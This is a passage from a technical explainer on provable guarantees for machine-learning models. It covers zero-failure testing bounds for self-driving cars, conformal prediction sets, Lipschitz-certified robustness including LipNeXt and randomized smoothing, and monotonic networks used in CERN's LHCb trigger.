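An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9. Those odds must then rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles without a death, well above RAND's figure. The method is also stricter than RAND's when deaths occur. In an example with 43 deaths, an assessor who started at 90% confidence needs 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion under the classical calculation. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim that the car's fatality rate is lower than the rate in the original belief.

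The saving depends on whether the 90% confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of that confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. This is a sensible way to combine proof and testing, since the proof covers a small part and the test covers the whole car. But someone still has to decide how much confidence the proof justifies, as a percentage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list, one of the people behind this work wrote that strong claims remain hard to prove and still depend heavily on prior confidence.

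Even a prior meant to express ignorance affects the estimated failure rate. After 1,000 cases without a failure, one common prior of this kind gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, and another gives about 1 in 2,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that assessors should use all the information they have, and that deliberately cautious limits can be counterproductive when someone uses them in a later decision.

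### What has to stay the same

The 3/n rule is a theorem, so it can mislead only if its conditions fail. They fail often.

The test cases have to resemble the cases in use and occur in the same proportions. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to work out its reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

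The cases also have to be independent. If 1,000 readings come from only 50 patients, they may count as no more than 50 cases, which would raise the upper limit from 0.3% to nearly 6%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to situations where the assessor doubts that successive miles are independent. That doubt is reasonable for a fleet of cars that share the same software.

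A guarantee based on testing holds only if conditions stay as they were during the test. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and then moves to another. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs another 19 million clean miles there. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the car needs another 170 million, because the strong belief that it had met its safety goal applied to the first city.

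The same figures apply to a new version of the software in the same city. Every retraining starts a new record, and the old one counts as evidence only to the extent that someone can argue the new model is no worse. A proof must also be redone, but if an automatic procedure produced it, a computer may be able to repeat it for the new weights without waiting for new cases.

Even if all these conditions hold, two models can have the same test results and behave differently on other inputs. Suppose a second alarm uses the score x1 + x2 − 1 for all readings. It matches the invented alarm wherever x1 is below x2. If all the ward's past patients had such readings, no test on their data could tell the two alarms apart. But at (0.9, 0.4), the second alarm scores 0.3 and sounds, while the invented alarm does not.

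D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022). They trained sets of models that differed only in details such as the random numbers used at the start of training. The models did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their performance differed much more in stress tests, for instance when a model for detecting eye disease received images from a type of camera missing from its training data. The ordinary test could not reveal these differences, so the choice among the models was in effect arbitrary.

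How often this matters in practice is less clear. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many models on shifted data and usually found that those with the best ordinary test scores also did best after the shift. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney et al., 2023) later found real datasets where models with better ordinary test scores tended to do worse after the shift. A good test score is therefore often a useful guide to performance under new conditions, but you can't tell from the score alone whether a particular case is an exception.

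### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

Testing on past cases gives a limit on how often a model is wrong. Conformal prediction uses past cases to turn the model's single answer into a set of answers, large enough to contain the true one with a probability the user chooses, called the coverage. Bellotti and Zhao recount in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) that Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group developed the method in the 1990s.

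Suppose a patient has one of four diseases, A, B, C or D, and a trained model gives a probability for each. The hospital wants sets with 90% coverage. It proceeds as follows:

1. It collects a calibration set, which consists of patients whose disease is known and whose data played no part in training. Here there are 19.
2. For each of them, it records the probability that the model gave to the disease the patient really had. This is the patient's conformity score. A low score means that the truth surprised the model.
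3. It sorts the scores. Suppose the lowest are 0.04, 0.11, 0.19 and 0.28, and the other 15 are higher.
4. It takes the second-lowest score, 0.11, as the threshold.
5. For a new patient, it reports every disease to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.11.

If the model gives a new patient 0.05 for A, 0.62 for B, 0.08 for C and 0.25 for D, the set is {B, D}. For a patient with 0.95 for B and near 0 for the others, the set is {B}. For a patient with 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20, the set contains all four diseases, so the doctor at least learns that the model cannot narrow them down.

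The argument relies on the order of the scores, so it holds for any disease or model. If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 19, their score, which nobody knows yet, is equally likely to hold any of the 20 places in the order. The set misses the true disease only if that score is below 0.11, which makes it the lowest or second-lowest of the 20. The chance of that is 2 in 20, so the coverage is 90%. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage.

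This argument relies on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the 20 patients would have been just as likely to appear in any other order. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable, though exchangeability is a slightly weaker condition. The argument does not depend on the model's weights, any limit on its slope, or even its accuracy, so conformal prediction, like randomized smoothing, gives a guarantee about a black box.

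A bad model still produces valid sets, but they are large. If a model gives every disease a probability of 0.25 for every patient, all the calibration scores are 0.25 and every set contains all four diseases. Higher coverage also makes the sets larger. For 95% coverage, the threshold drops to the lowest score, 0.04, and the patient who had {B, D} now gets all four diseases. For 99%, the hospital would need at least 99 calibration patients to exclude any disease, and it has only 19.

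Bellotti and Zhao report an experiment in which a conformal method and a rival method estimated ranges for the age of a child's bones from X-rays. The conformal ranges contained the true age about as often as guaranteed, while the rival's were far off, sometimes too wide and sometimes too narrow. Bellotti and Zhao still advise users to check on test data how often the ranges contain the true value, since a programming error or a change in the population would void the guarantee.

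### An average over patients

Bellotti and Zhao give an example in which a patient called John Smith receives the set {B, D} at 95% confidence, which they explain as a 95% probability that his disease is B or D. But the theorem guarantees 95% only on average over all the patients who might be picked at random. For patients with John Smith's age and symptoms, the probability that the set contains the true disease may be 99% or 60%.

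The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. Some samples of 19 patients give a threshold that is too high, which makes the prediction sets too small for all later patients. If the patients are independent draws, about one sample in 20 gives a threshold with true coverage below 77.5%. The hospital can largely fix this by collecting more cases. With 1,000 calibration patients, the true coverage will almost always be between 87% and 93%.

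More data doesn't remove differences in coverage between groups of patients. Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients belong to a group with 95% coverage, and the other 10% to a group with 45%. The overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, as promised, but the prediction sets miss the true disease for 55% of the smaller group. A milder difference of the same kind appears in the IIHS study of driverless cars. According to Clubic, the study found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate overall but 4% higher in Austin.

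If the hospital knows which groups matter, it can calibrate each one separately. The argument about the 20 places then holds within each group, so each has its own 90% coverage guarantee. This requires a calibration set for every group, with at least nine patients in each for 90% coverage and many more for stable results. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) extends this to overlapping groups, such as women and people over 70. But someone still has to list the groups in advance, and the guarantee doesn't cover groups left off the list.

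Barber, Candès and colleagues showed in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (2021) that shrinking the groups until each contains one kind of patient can't give useful guarantees without further assumptions. A sample will usually contain nobody with exactly John Smith's readings, so a method that assumes nothing about how patients with similar readings compare has no information about him. To be sure of covering people like him, it would have to give uselessly large sets. Knowing how the disease varies with the readings would help, but a known limit on the model's slope doesn't provide that, because it describes the model and not the patients.

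Changes over time break exchangeability, and researchers have found two partial repairs. One applies when only the mix of patients changes, while patients with the same readings have the same diseases as before. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) that weighting the calibration cases is then enough to keep the coverage guarantee. If half of the calibration patients are over 70 but 80% of new patients are, each older patient counts 1.6 times and each younger one 0.4 times. The guarantee holds if the weights are right, but somebody has to estimate them. Weighting also cannot create missing cases. In Bellotti and Zhao's example of selection bias, a bank that builds a credit score on older, mostly male customers may then apply it to younger applicants who behave differently.

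The other repair needs almost no assumptions about the data. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Gibbs and Candès proposed adjusting the threshold as true answers arrive, so that the sets grow after a miss and shrink slightly after a hit. Over a long run, the share of hits approaches 90% however the data change. But the method reacts to misses only after they happen, and it allows many misses in one week if other weeks have fewer. That suits forecasting the next day's electricity demand much better than diagnosing patients, where each miss means someone gets the wrong diagnosis.

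## Bounding how far the output can move

A known Lipschitz constant limits how much the model's score can change for a given change in a patient's readings. This guarantee holds for each patient separately, whereas conformal prediction's holds on average over patients. The Lipschitz guarantee concerns the model alone, so it doesn't require the patient to resemble earlier ones.

### A safe distance around each input

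Suppose an alarm sounds when its score s is above 0, and a patient x has a positive score. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the score, and let x′ be any input for which the alarm stays silent. Then s(x′) is 0 or less, so

s(x) ≤ s(x) − s(x′) ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

Dividing by L shows that x′ is at least s(x)/L away from x. The same argument works for a patient with a negative score. No change to the input smaller than

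|s(x)| / L

can therefore change the decision. This distance is the certified radius. Once L is known, it costs almost nothing to compute, since the model calculates the score anyway.

For the invented alarm, we can work out L one layer at a time, using straight-line distance. If the two readings change by a and b, their sum changes by a + b and their difference by a − b. Since (a + b)² + (a − b)² = 2(a² + b²), the first layer multiplies every distance by √2, or 1.414. The ReLU step can't increase a distance. The last layer computes h1 − 1.5 h2, which changes by at most √(1² + 1.5²) = 1.803 times the distance that (h1, h2) moves. That gives L = 1.414 × 1.803 = 2.55. The patient at (0.4, 0.9) has a score of 0.3, so the certified radius is 0.3/2.55 = 0.118.

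With several classes, the margin takes the place of the score. Suppose the list of scores moves by at most L times the distance that the input moves. The margin shrinks fastest if the top score falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount, and it then shrinks by √2 times the distance that the scores move. The certified radius is

margin / (√2 × L).

With L = 1, scores of 4.1 and 4.0 give a radius of 0.07, while scores of 9 and 2 give 4.95. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) extends the result to other distance measures, which replace √2 with a different factor.

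A large margin gives only a weak guarantee unless L is small. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on the same small photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 to the image was enough to reduce it to zero, while a network with a limited slope had a certified radius of 0.24. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that rounding in real computers can invalidate such certificates.

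### Why the certificate is cautious

The alarm's decision at (0.4, 0.9) is more stable than the certificate guarantees. The nearest point where the score reaches 0 is (0.25, 0.75), at a distance of 0.212, so the certified radius is only a little over half the true distance. Overestimating the Lipschitz constant makes the certified radius smaller, but the guarantee still holds.

In this case, the certificate is too small because it uses the steepest slope anywhere in the domain. That slope, 2.55, occurs only where x1 is greater than x2. Around (0.4, 0.9) the slope is 1.414, and 0.3/1.414 gives the true distance of 0.212. The steeper piece begins 0.354 away, so an analyst who knew this could safely use the lower slope. But that would require a separate analysis around every input, whereas a single constant works for all of them.

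Multiplying the layers' constants can loosen the bound far more. Suppose one layer doubles x1 and halves x2, and the next layer halves x1 and doubles x2. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but each layer can double a distance, so the product of their constants is 4. With 50 such pairs, the true constant would still be 1, but the product would be about 10³⁰. This looseness helps explain why the limits that Khromov and Singh computed for ResNet50 were so far apart.

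### Building networks with a known constant

Researchers can avoid most of this waste by limiting each layer's constant from the start. The constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so if no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the whole network can't either, however deep it is. Such a network is called 1-Lipschitz.

A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W has a Lipschitz constant equal to the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. Dividing W by its spectral norm makes the constant 1, but the layer may still shrink vectors in other directions almost to nothing. After many such layers, most differences between inputs disappear, and so do the margins.

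Orthogonal matrices don't have this problem. They satisfy WᵀW = I, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. For any two inputs,

‖Wx − Wx′‖² = (x − x′)ᵀWᵀW(x − x′) = ‖x − x′‖²,

so the layer preserves every distance. Rotations and reflections are the familiar examples. The alarm's first layer is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, which is why multiplying its layers' constants wasted nothing.

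One way to get orthogonal weights is to add a penalty to the training loss, such as the squared size of WᵀW − I, which is 0 only for orthogonal matrices. The penalty competes with accuracy, so training usually ends with matrices that are only close to orthogonal. Small excesses compound across layers, so if each of 50 layers had a norm of 1.02, the product would be about 2.7.

Parameterisation makes the matrix exactly orthogonal by using a formula to build it from free numbers that training adjusts. In two dimensions, a single number t is enough, because the matrix with rows (cos t, −sin t) and (sin t, cos t) is a rotation by the angle t for any value of t. Similar formulas exist for larger matrices. The computer has to evaluate the formula at every training step, but it can often store the finished matrix for later use.

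A third method uses training steps that keep the weights orthogonal. The weights start out orthogonal, and each update multiplies them by a small rotation. This is called optimisation on the manifold, because the set of orthogonal matrices is a manifold.

The activation function matters too. ReLU never increases distances, but it erases any difference between negative numbers. Designers often use functions that keep more information, such as sorting the numbers in small groups or taking absolute values. ReLU is still usable in some designs. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with connections that skip layers can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function.

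### Training for large margins

A 1-Lipschitz network with a margin of 0.001 has a certified radius of 0.0007, which is valid but too small to be useful. Training therefore has to enlarge the margins as well. In an ordinary network, training can do this by increasing the weights, but that raises the Lipschitz constant L by the same factor and leaves the radius unchanged. The constraint on a 1-Lipschitz network prevents this, so training has to move the decision boundary away from the training examples.

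One loss function that encourages this is

max(0, √2 × L × r − margin),

where r is the radius wanted and the margin is the true class's score minus the highest other score. For r = 0.141 and L = 1, the loss falls to 0 once the margin reaches 0.2. Moving the boundary away from one example can bring it closer to another, so a larger r may improve the radii of easy cases at the expense of hard ones.

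### LipNeXt

The usual measure of success is certified robust accuracy, the share of test cases for which a network's prediction is both correct and certified at a given radius. Each certificate proves that the prediction stays the same for every input within that radius of the test case, but the percentage is an average over a finite test set.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents 1-Lipschitz networks with 1 billion and 2 billion weights, whereas most earlier ones had at most 32 million. Each training step rotates the weight matrices along the manifold of orthogonal matrices. Computing the rotation exactly is slow, but the steps are small, so an approximation with a few matrix multiplications is usually enough. The approximation errors accumulate, so after each pass through the training data the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

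Image networks usually combine neighbouring pixels by convolution, which computes a weighted sum over a small window. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single grid of numbers, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it shifts the whole grid, with or without a change of sign. Each layer of LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its grids by one pixel up, down, left or right, and orthogonal matrices mix the results. Removing the shifts cut accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

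The main test used ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. The 2-billion-weight network classified 57.0% of the test images correctly and had a certified robust accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255, or 0.141. A second network of the same size, trained for a radius of 1, classified 41.0% correctly and had a certified robust accuracy of 22.4%.

At radius 1, the best earlier 1-Lipschitz network in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2%. Progress at radius 36/255 is less clear, because BRONet, an earlier network, reached 37.6% without extra computer-generated training images and 40.7% with them. LipNeXt did not use such images on ImageNet.

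Both radii are small. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so a distance of 36/255 allows one colour value to change by 36 steps, or many values to change by much less. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by one step already gives a distance of about 1.5.

### Whether certified robustness has to cost accuracy

The best unconstrained networks passed 90% accuracy on ImageNet in 2021, although they learned from far more images than LipNeXt did. The accuracy gap might come from limiting the slope or from how researchers train these networks.

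Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that requiring a classifier to be 1-Lipschitz doesn't limit how accurate it can be. Dividing the scores of any ordinary network with Lipschitz constant L by L gives a 1-Lipschitz network that predicts exactly the same classes. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on images with random labels, which only a very flexible network can memorise. The argument doesn't extend to models whose numerical output matters, since dividing a forecast by L changes the forecast.

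But dividing the scores by L also divides the margins by L, so the certified radii stay as small as they were. The argument proves that a 1-Lipschitz network can be accurate, but it does not settle whether one can be accurate with large radii.

The accuracy of a 1-Lipschitz network depends heavily on the training loss. Cross-entropy, the most common loss, keeps falling as score differences grow, even after the right class has the highest score. A 1-Lipschitz network can't give nearby inputs very different scores, so training with the default settings tends to widen the margins on easy cases instead of getting hard ones right. Rescaling the scores inside the loss changes that balance. With suitable settings, Béthune and colleagues reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small 1-Lipschitz network.

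Allowing a larger L has much the same effect as rescaling. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) trained similar networks on CIFAR-10 with different values of L. In the table, clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images, and the attack is a standard set of programs that search for a harmful change within a distance of 0.5.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, distance 0.5 | Certified robust accuracy, radius 36/255 |
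|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.0% | 0.3% | None |
| Training on attacked images | 87.0% | 61.9% | None |
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |

Raising the limit from 1 to 4 improved all three figures, so at L = 1 the networks lost some clean accuracy without any gain in the other two. Above 4, clean accuracy rose while the other two fell, so these networks face a trade-off in that range.

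The network trained on attacked images did better under attack than any of the certified ones and was more accurate than most of them. But an attack can only find weaknesses, not prove there are none, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robustness. Brau and colleagues note that stronger attacks have repeatedly defeated defences that had looked effective. A certificate gives a lower limit that no future attack can break, though that limit can be very conservative. With L = 128, the attack failed on about a third of the images at a distance of 0.5, yet the certificates covered fewer than 1% at less than a third of that distance.

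The choice of L also affects whether the model's predicted probabilities are reliable. At L = 1, they were about 23 percentage points too low on average, because the slope limit kept the network's confidence from rising steeply enough. Chiron and colleagues' method adjusts L during training until the probabilities match how often the predictions are correct. L settled near 35, with a clean accuracy of 86.6% and a certified accuracy of 34.5%.

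Some trade-off is unavoidable if the classes lie very close together. Two images from different classes that are less than 2r apart can't both be correctly classified and certified at radius r, because a point halfway between them would need two labels. Béthune and colleagues cite evidence that the classes in CIFAR-10 and other common collections don't overlap. If the gaps are wide enough, a classifier with perfect accuracy and useful radii exists for these images, but training isn't guaranteed to find it.

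More data and larger networks raise certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, doubling the training set adds about 5 percentage points, according to Brau and colleagues. With generated images and 512 million weights, LipNeXt reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. Its clean accuracy almost equals that of the ordinary network in the table, but that network was much smaller and had less data. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making LipNeXt four times wider raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% and also raised clean accuracy.

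These results suggest that much of the loss at small radii comes from limited data, network size and training methods. Removing it may still take a prohibitive amount of computation. For networks without certificates, the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 74%, after more than 10²¹ training operations. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that reaching the predicted ceiling of about 90% would take around 10³⁰. On ImageNet, nobody has come close to closing the gap for certified networks.

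### Why attention layers break the bound

LipNeXt avoids attention layers because their slope is unbounded, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021).

For example, suppose each word is a single number, and the layer replaces the first number, x₁, with a weighted average of all the numbers. The weight on each number xⱼ is proportional to e^(x₁xⱼ), so the weights depend on the input. For the sequence (x₁, a, −a), the slope of this average at x₁ = 0 is (1 + 2a²)/3. The slope is 67 when a is 10 and 6,667 when a is 100, and it grows without limit as a increases.

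*How Smooth Is Attention?*, by Castin, Ablin and Peyré, proves that for inputs of limited magnitude, the Lipschitz constant of self-attention grows at most in proportion to the square root of the sequence length. This is a useful limit for one layer, but a language model has many layers, and the bound for the whole model is the product of their constants.

Researchers have also redesigned the attention layer. Kim and colleagues replaced the product of inputs with a squared distance, and *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes a layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1. But limiting the slope has reduced accuracy in language models. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports a model with 145 million weights and a bound below 10 that reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% required a bound of 10²⁶⁴.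 With that bound, even a margin of 100 would give a certified radius below 10⁻²⁶².

Analysing the slope around one input at a time works better. Havens, Araujo and colleagues used this approach in *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* to obtain informative certificates for attention-based image networks. But Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based network with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

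### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote of a classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an input, also works for networks with attention layers because it uses only the classifier's outputs. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks it and Lipschitz networks as the leading approaches when input changes are measured by straight-line distance.

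For images, the noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that the original classifier gives the winning class to a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the certified radius is

σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 if p is 90%, and 1.16 if p is 99%.

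Randomized smoothing gives the Lipschitz certificate in another form. Two nearby images produce clouds of noisy copies that largely overlap, so the original classifier must assign similar proportions of each cloud to each class, however erratic it is on single images. Φ⁻¹(p) falls fastest when the boundary between two classes is flat and the image moves straight towards it. Moving a distance d then lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by d/σ, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/σ. Φ⁻¹(p) reaches 0 when p is one half, so dividing its current value by 1/σ gives the radius.

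p is high only if the original classifier works well on noisy inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares earlier smoothing methods on CIFAR-10 at a Manhattan radius of 0.5. With ordinary training, they certified 10% to 13% of the images, about as many as guessing would get right. Training on noisy images raised this to 56–70%.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from a sample and uses a lower confidence limit. If the network gives the same answer for all n noisy copies, the limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n), by the same reasoning as for a clean test record. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then 1.23 for 1,000 copies and 1.91 for 100,000. The certificate can be wrong if the sample happens to be unusually favourable, but at 99.9% confidence the chance of this is at most 0.1% for each certificate.

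Hu and colleagues consider even this risk unacceptable when security is critical. Reducing it requires a moderate increase in the number of noisy copies, although they object that it takes many more. For a unanimous vote, cutting the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius.

The computing time that basic smoothing needs is a greater obstacle. According to *RRISE* (2026), the standard procedure uses up to 100,000 copies of each image and takes more than 1,500 hours of GPU time for 50,000 ImageNet images, or nearly two minutes each. A car can't wait that long to recognise a pedestrian. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses a Lipschitz network to label every pixel of a street scene and certify the result in under a tenth of a second, about 600 times faster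 than smoothing.

Faster versions of smoothing need further assumptions or approximations. RRISE trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote and uses conformal calibration to turn its predictions into radii, so the guarantee also depends on new images coming from the same source as the calibration images. Laplace-bridged smoothing is nearly ten times faster than the standard method, but it approximates the network as linear near each image, so its radii depend on how accurate that approximation is.

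## Fixing the direction of the response

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a score can change for a given change in input, but not whether the score rises or falls. An alarm whose score changes slowly can therefore still turn off as a patient gets worse. Preventing this requires a guarantee about the direction of the change.

### Monotonic in one input and in several

A response f is monotonic in one input if raising it alone never lowers the output. To extend this to a chosen set of inputs, compare two patients, x and x′, who differ only in those inputs. The response is monotonic in the set if

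f(x′) ≥ f(x)

whenever each chosen input is at least as high for x′ as for x. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, use this definition. A response that is monotonic in each input separately meets it automatically, since one can get from x to x′ by raising the inputs one at a time. The definition doesn't apply when one chosen input rises and another falls. For inputs where lower is worse, such as blood oxygen, designers reverse the sign.

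A certified radius covers only patients close to one the model has already scored, but monotonicity gives guarantees at any distance. If a monotonic alarm sounds at (0.4, 0.7), it also sounds for every patient whose first reading is at least 0.4 and whose second is at least 0.7, so one calculation gives the result for all of them. Unlike a bounded slope, monotonicity also carries over from the score to the decision.

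The invented hospital alarm lacks this property. For a patient with x2 at 0.6, the score rises as x1 rises from 0, reaching 0.2 at x1 = 0.6. Beyond that point, the unit h2 switches on and the score falls by 0.5 per unit of x1. At x1 = 1.0 the score is 0, and the alarm goes silent because it needs a score above 0. For a patient with x2 at 0.55, it goes silent when x1 reaches 0.75.

The patients whom the alarm misses in this way lie in a thin triangle, with x2 between 0.5 and 0.6, that covers 2.5% of the square of possible readings. The share of real patients who fall there may be much smaller, because the two readings may tend to worsen together. If it is one in 1,000, a test set of 200 patients has an 82% chance of containing none of them. If the test set did contain one, the miss would count as a single error. Each patient is recorded once, with one value of x1, so the test set wouldn't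 show that a lower x1 would have set off the alarm.

### Adding a term that outweighs any fall

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, build the direction into the model. They start with a network g whose output changes by at most λ per unit of change in any input, which they ensure by limiting its weights during training. They then add the chosen inputs, multiplied by λ:

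f(x) = g(x) + λ × (sum of the chosen inputs).

If a chosen input rises by d, the added term rises by exactly λd and g falls by at most λd, so f can't fall.

With λ = 1, one function that this construction can produce for the alarm uses g = −1 − h2. That gives

f = x1 + x2 − 1 − h2,

which is the original alarm with the weight on h2 reduced from 1.5 to 1. For the patient with x2 at 0.6, the score now stays at 0.2 as x1 goes from 0.6 to 1.0. No choice of g and λ can bring back the weight of 1.5.

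The added term has to be present during training so that g can adapt to it. Adding it to a finished network would shift every score. The proof holds for any weights within the limit, so retraining doesn't require a new one.

The limit on g uses Manhattan distance (the 1-norm), so the slope of g in each input can be anywhere from −λ to λ, whatever its slopes in the other inputs are. After the addition, the slope of f in each chosen input can be anywhere from 0 to 2λ. A limit based on straight-line distance would also make f monotonic, but it would exclude many useful functions because the squares of g's slopes could add up to at most λ². For example, f could never be flat in two chosen inputs at once, because g would need a slope of −λ in both, and the squares of those slopes add up to 2λ². If f had equal slopes in the two inputs, each would be at least 0.29λ. With ten chosen inputs and equal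 slopes, each would be at least 0.68λ.

The response is flat only where g falls as steeply as the limit allows, which is hard for a ReLU network with limited weights to achieve. Kitouni and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with sorting in small groups, a common choice in 1-Lipschitz networks. Nolte and colleagues explain that, if the weights are limited in a suitable way, such networks can approximate every monotonic function whose slopes stay within the allowed ranges. Designers can raise λ to widen those ranges, or rescale an input to give it its own range.

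*A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks* (Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, 2024) objects that the designer has to know the right Lipschitz constant in advance, and that the weight limits become severe in deep networks. Developers can handle the first problem by trying several values and comparing the results on validation data. The second matters less for small networks, and the best-known application uses very small ones.

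### Choosing collisions at CERN

Kitouni and colleagues designed their network for LHCb, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN. LHCb studies particles that contain a beauty or charm quark. Its detector detects about 30 million collision events per second, too many to store, so software called the trigger selects around 100,000 of them. In *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*, Delaney, Schulte and colleagues (2023) stress that the discarded events are lost for good.

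The particles of interest typically travel about a centimetre before they decay, so a decay away from the collision point suggests one of these particles. But at extreme distances most candidates are background, for instance from particles that hit the detector material. An ordinary network trained on simulated collisions therefore gives the most distant decays low scores. This maximises the number of correct selections in the training data, but physicists especially want the longest-lived particles. Some theories of dark matter also predict unknown particles that would decay even further out, and a training set can't include examples of them. The LHCb physicists therefore required that the score never fall as a candidate's momentum or its distance from the collision point increases.

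Kitouni and colleagues compared the options on simulated data, using only two inputs. The AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random genuine case above a random background case, was 0.94 for an unconstrained network and 0.93 for the monotonic one. The monotonic network selected a few percent fewer of the wanted particles overall, but the fraction it selected hardly varied with particle lifetime above a few picoseconds. A monotonic collection of decision trees did equally well in both respects, but its decision boundary was jagged, and sudden changes in what the trigger selects complicate later measurements. The full network, with four inputs and three layers, ran four times faster than the decision trees that LHCb had planned to use.

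The guarantee covers the network's inputs, and lifetime is not one of them. Delaney and colleagues describe the trigger's second stage, where the network for pairs of tracks has nine inputs and is monotonic in four of them. It kept more of the most displaced decays than an unconstrained network did, but its success rate still dropped at the largest displacements, where the other inputs look more like background.

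The problem grew when the collider went from one collision per beam crossing to about five. The software sometimes combines tracks from two different collisions into a decay that seems to have happened far away. In *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes*, Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that the monotonic network's success rate for pairs fell by about 2.5 percentage points per picosecond beyond 4 picoseconds. Adding a penalty during training reduced the drop to 1.1 points per picosecond. The penalty is useful but comes without a proof, because a constraint on the network's inputs can't fix the direction of its response to a quantity that isn't one of them.

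LHCb also uses Lipschitz networks to identify muons and electrons. *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks* (Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares them with networks of the same shape but no limit on the slope, using a simulated detector with varying distortions. The two performed identically with no distortion, and small distortions barely affected either. When the researchers moved two muon stations 20 millimetres in opposite directions, far more than anyone expects in practice, the Lipschitz network still found 83% of the muons, compared with 75% for the unconstrained one.

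The monotonic networks ran in the trigger from 2022. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) reports that they outperformed the previous run's decision trees. According to CERN's *Topological Trigger Update 2024 April* (2024), the team retrained both second-stage networks in spring 2024 and adjusted their Lipschitz constants. CERN switched off the collider on 29 June 2026 for an upgrade, and its successor is due to start in 2030.

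### Other ways to fix the direction

The oldest method for neural networks is to forbid negative weights. If the activation function also never decreases, raising an input can't lower the output. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) does this by squaring every weight, and cites proofs that such networks can approximate any monotonic function. Those proofs rely on activation functions that level off. With ReLU units and no negative weights, the output can only get steeper as the inputs rise. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to other activation functions. Narayan and Zhao also point out in *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice* that the hidden layers of an ordinary network can't have any negative weights even if only one input needs a fixed direction.

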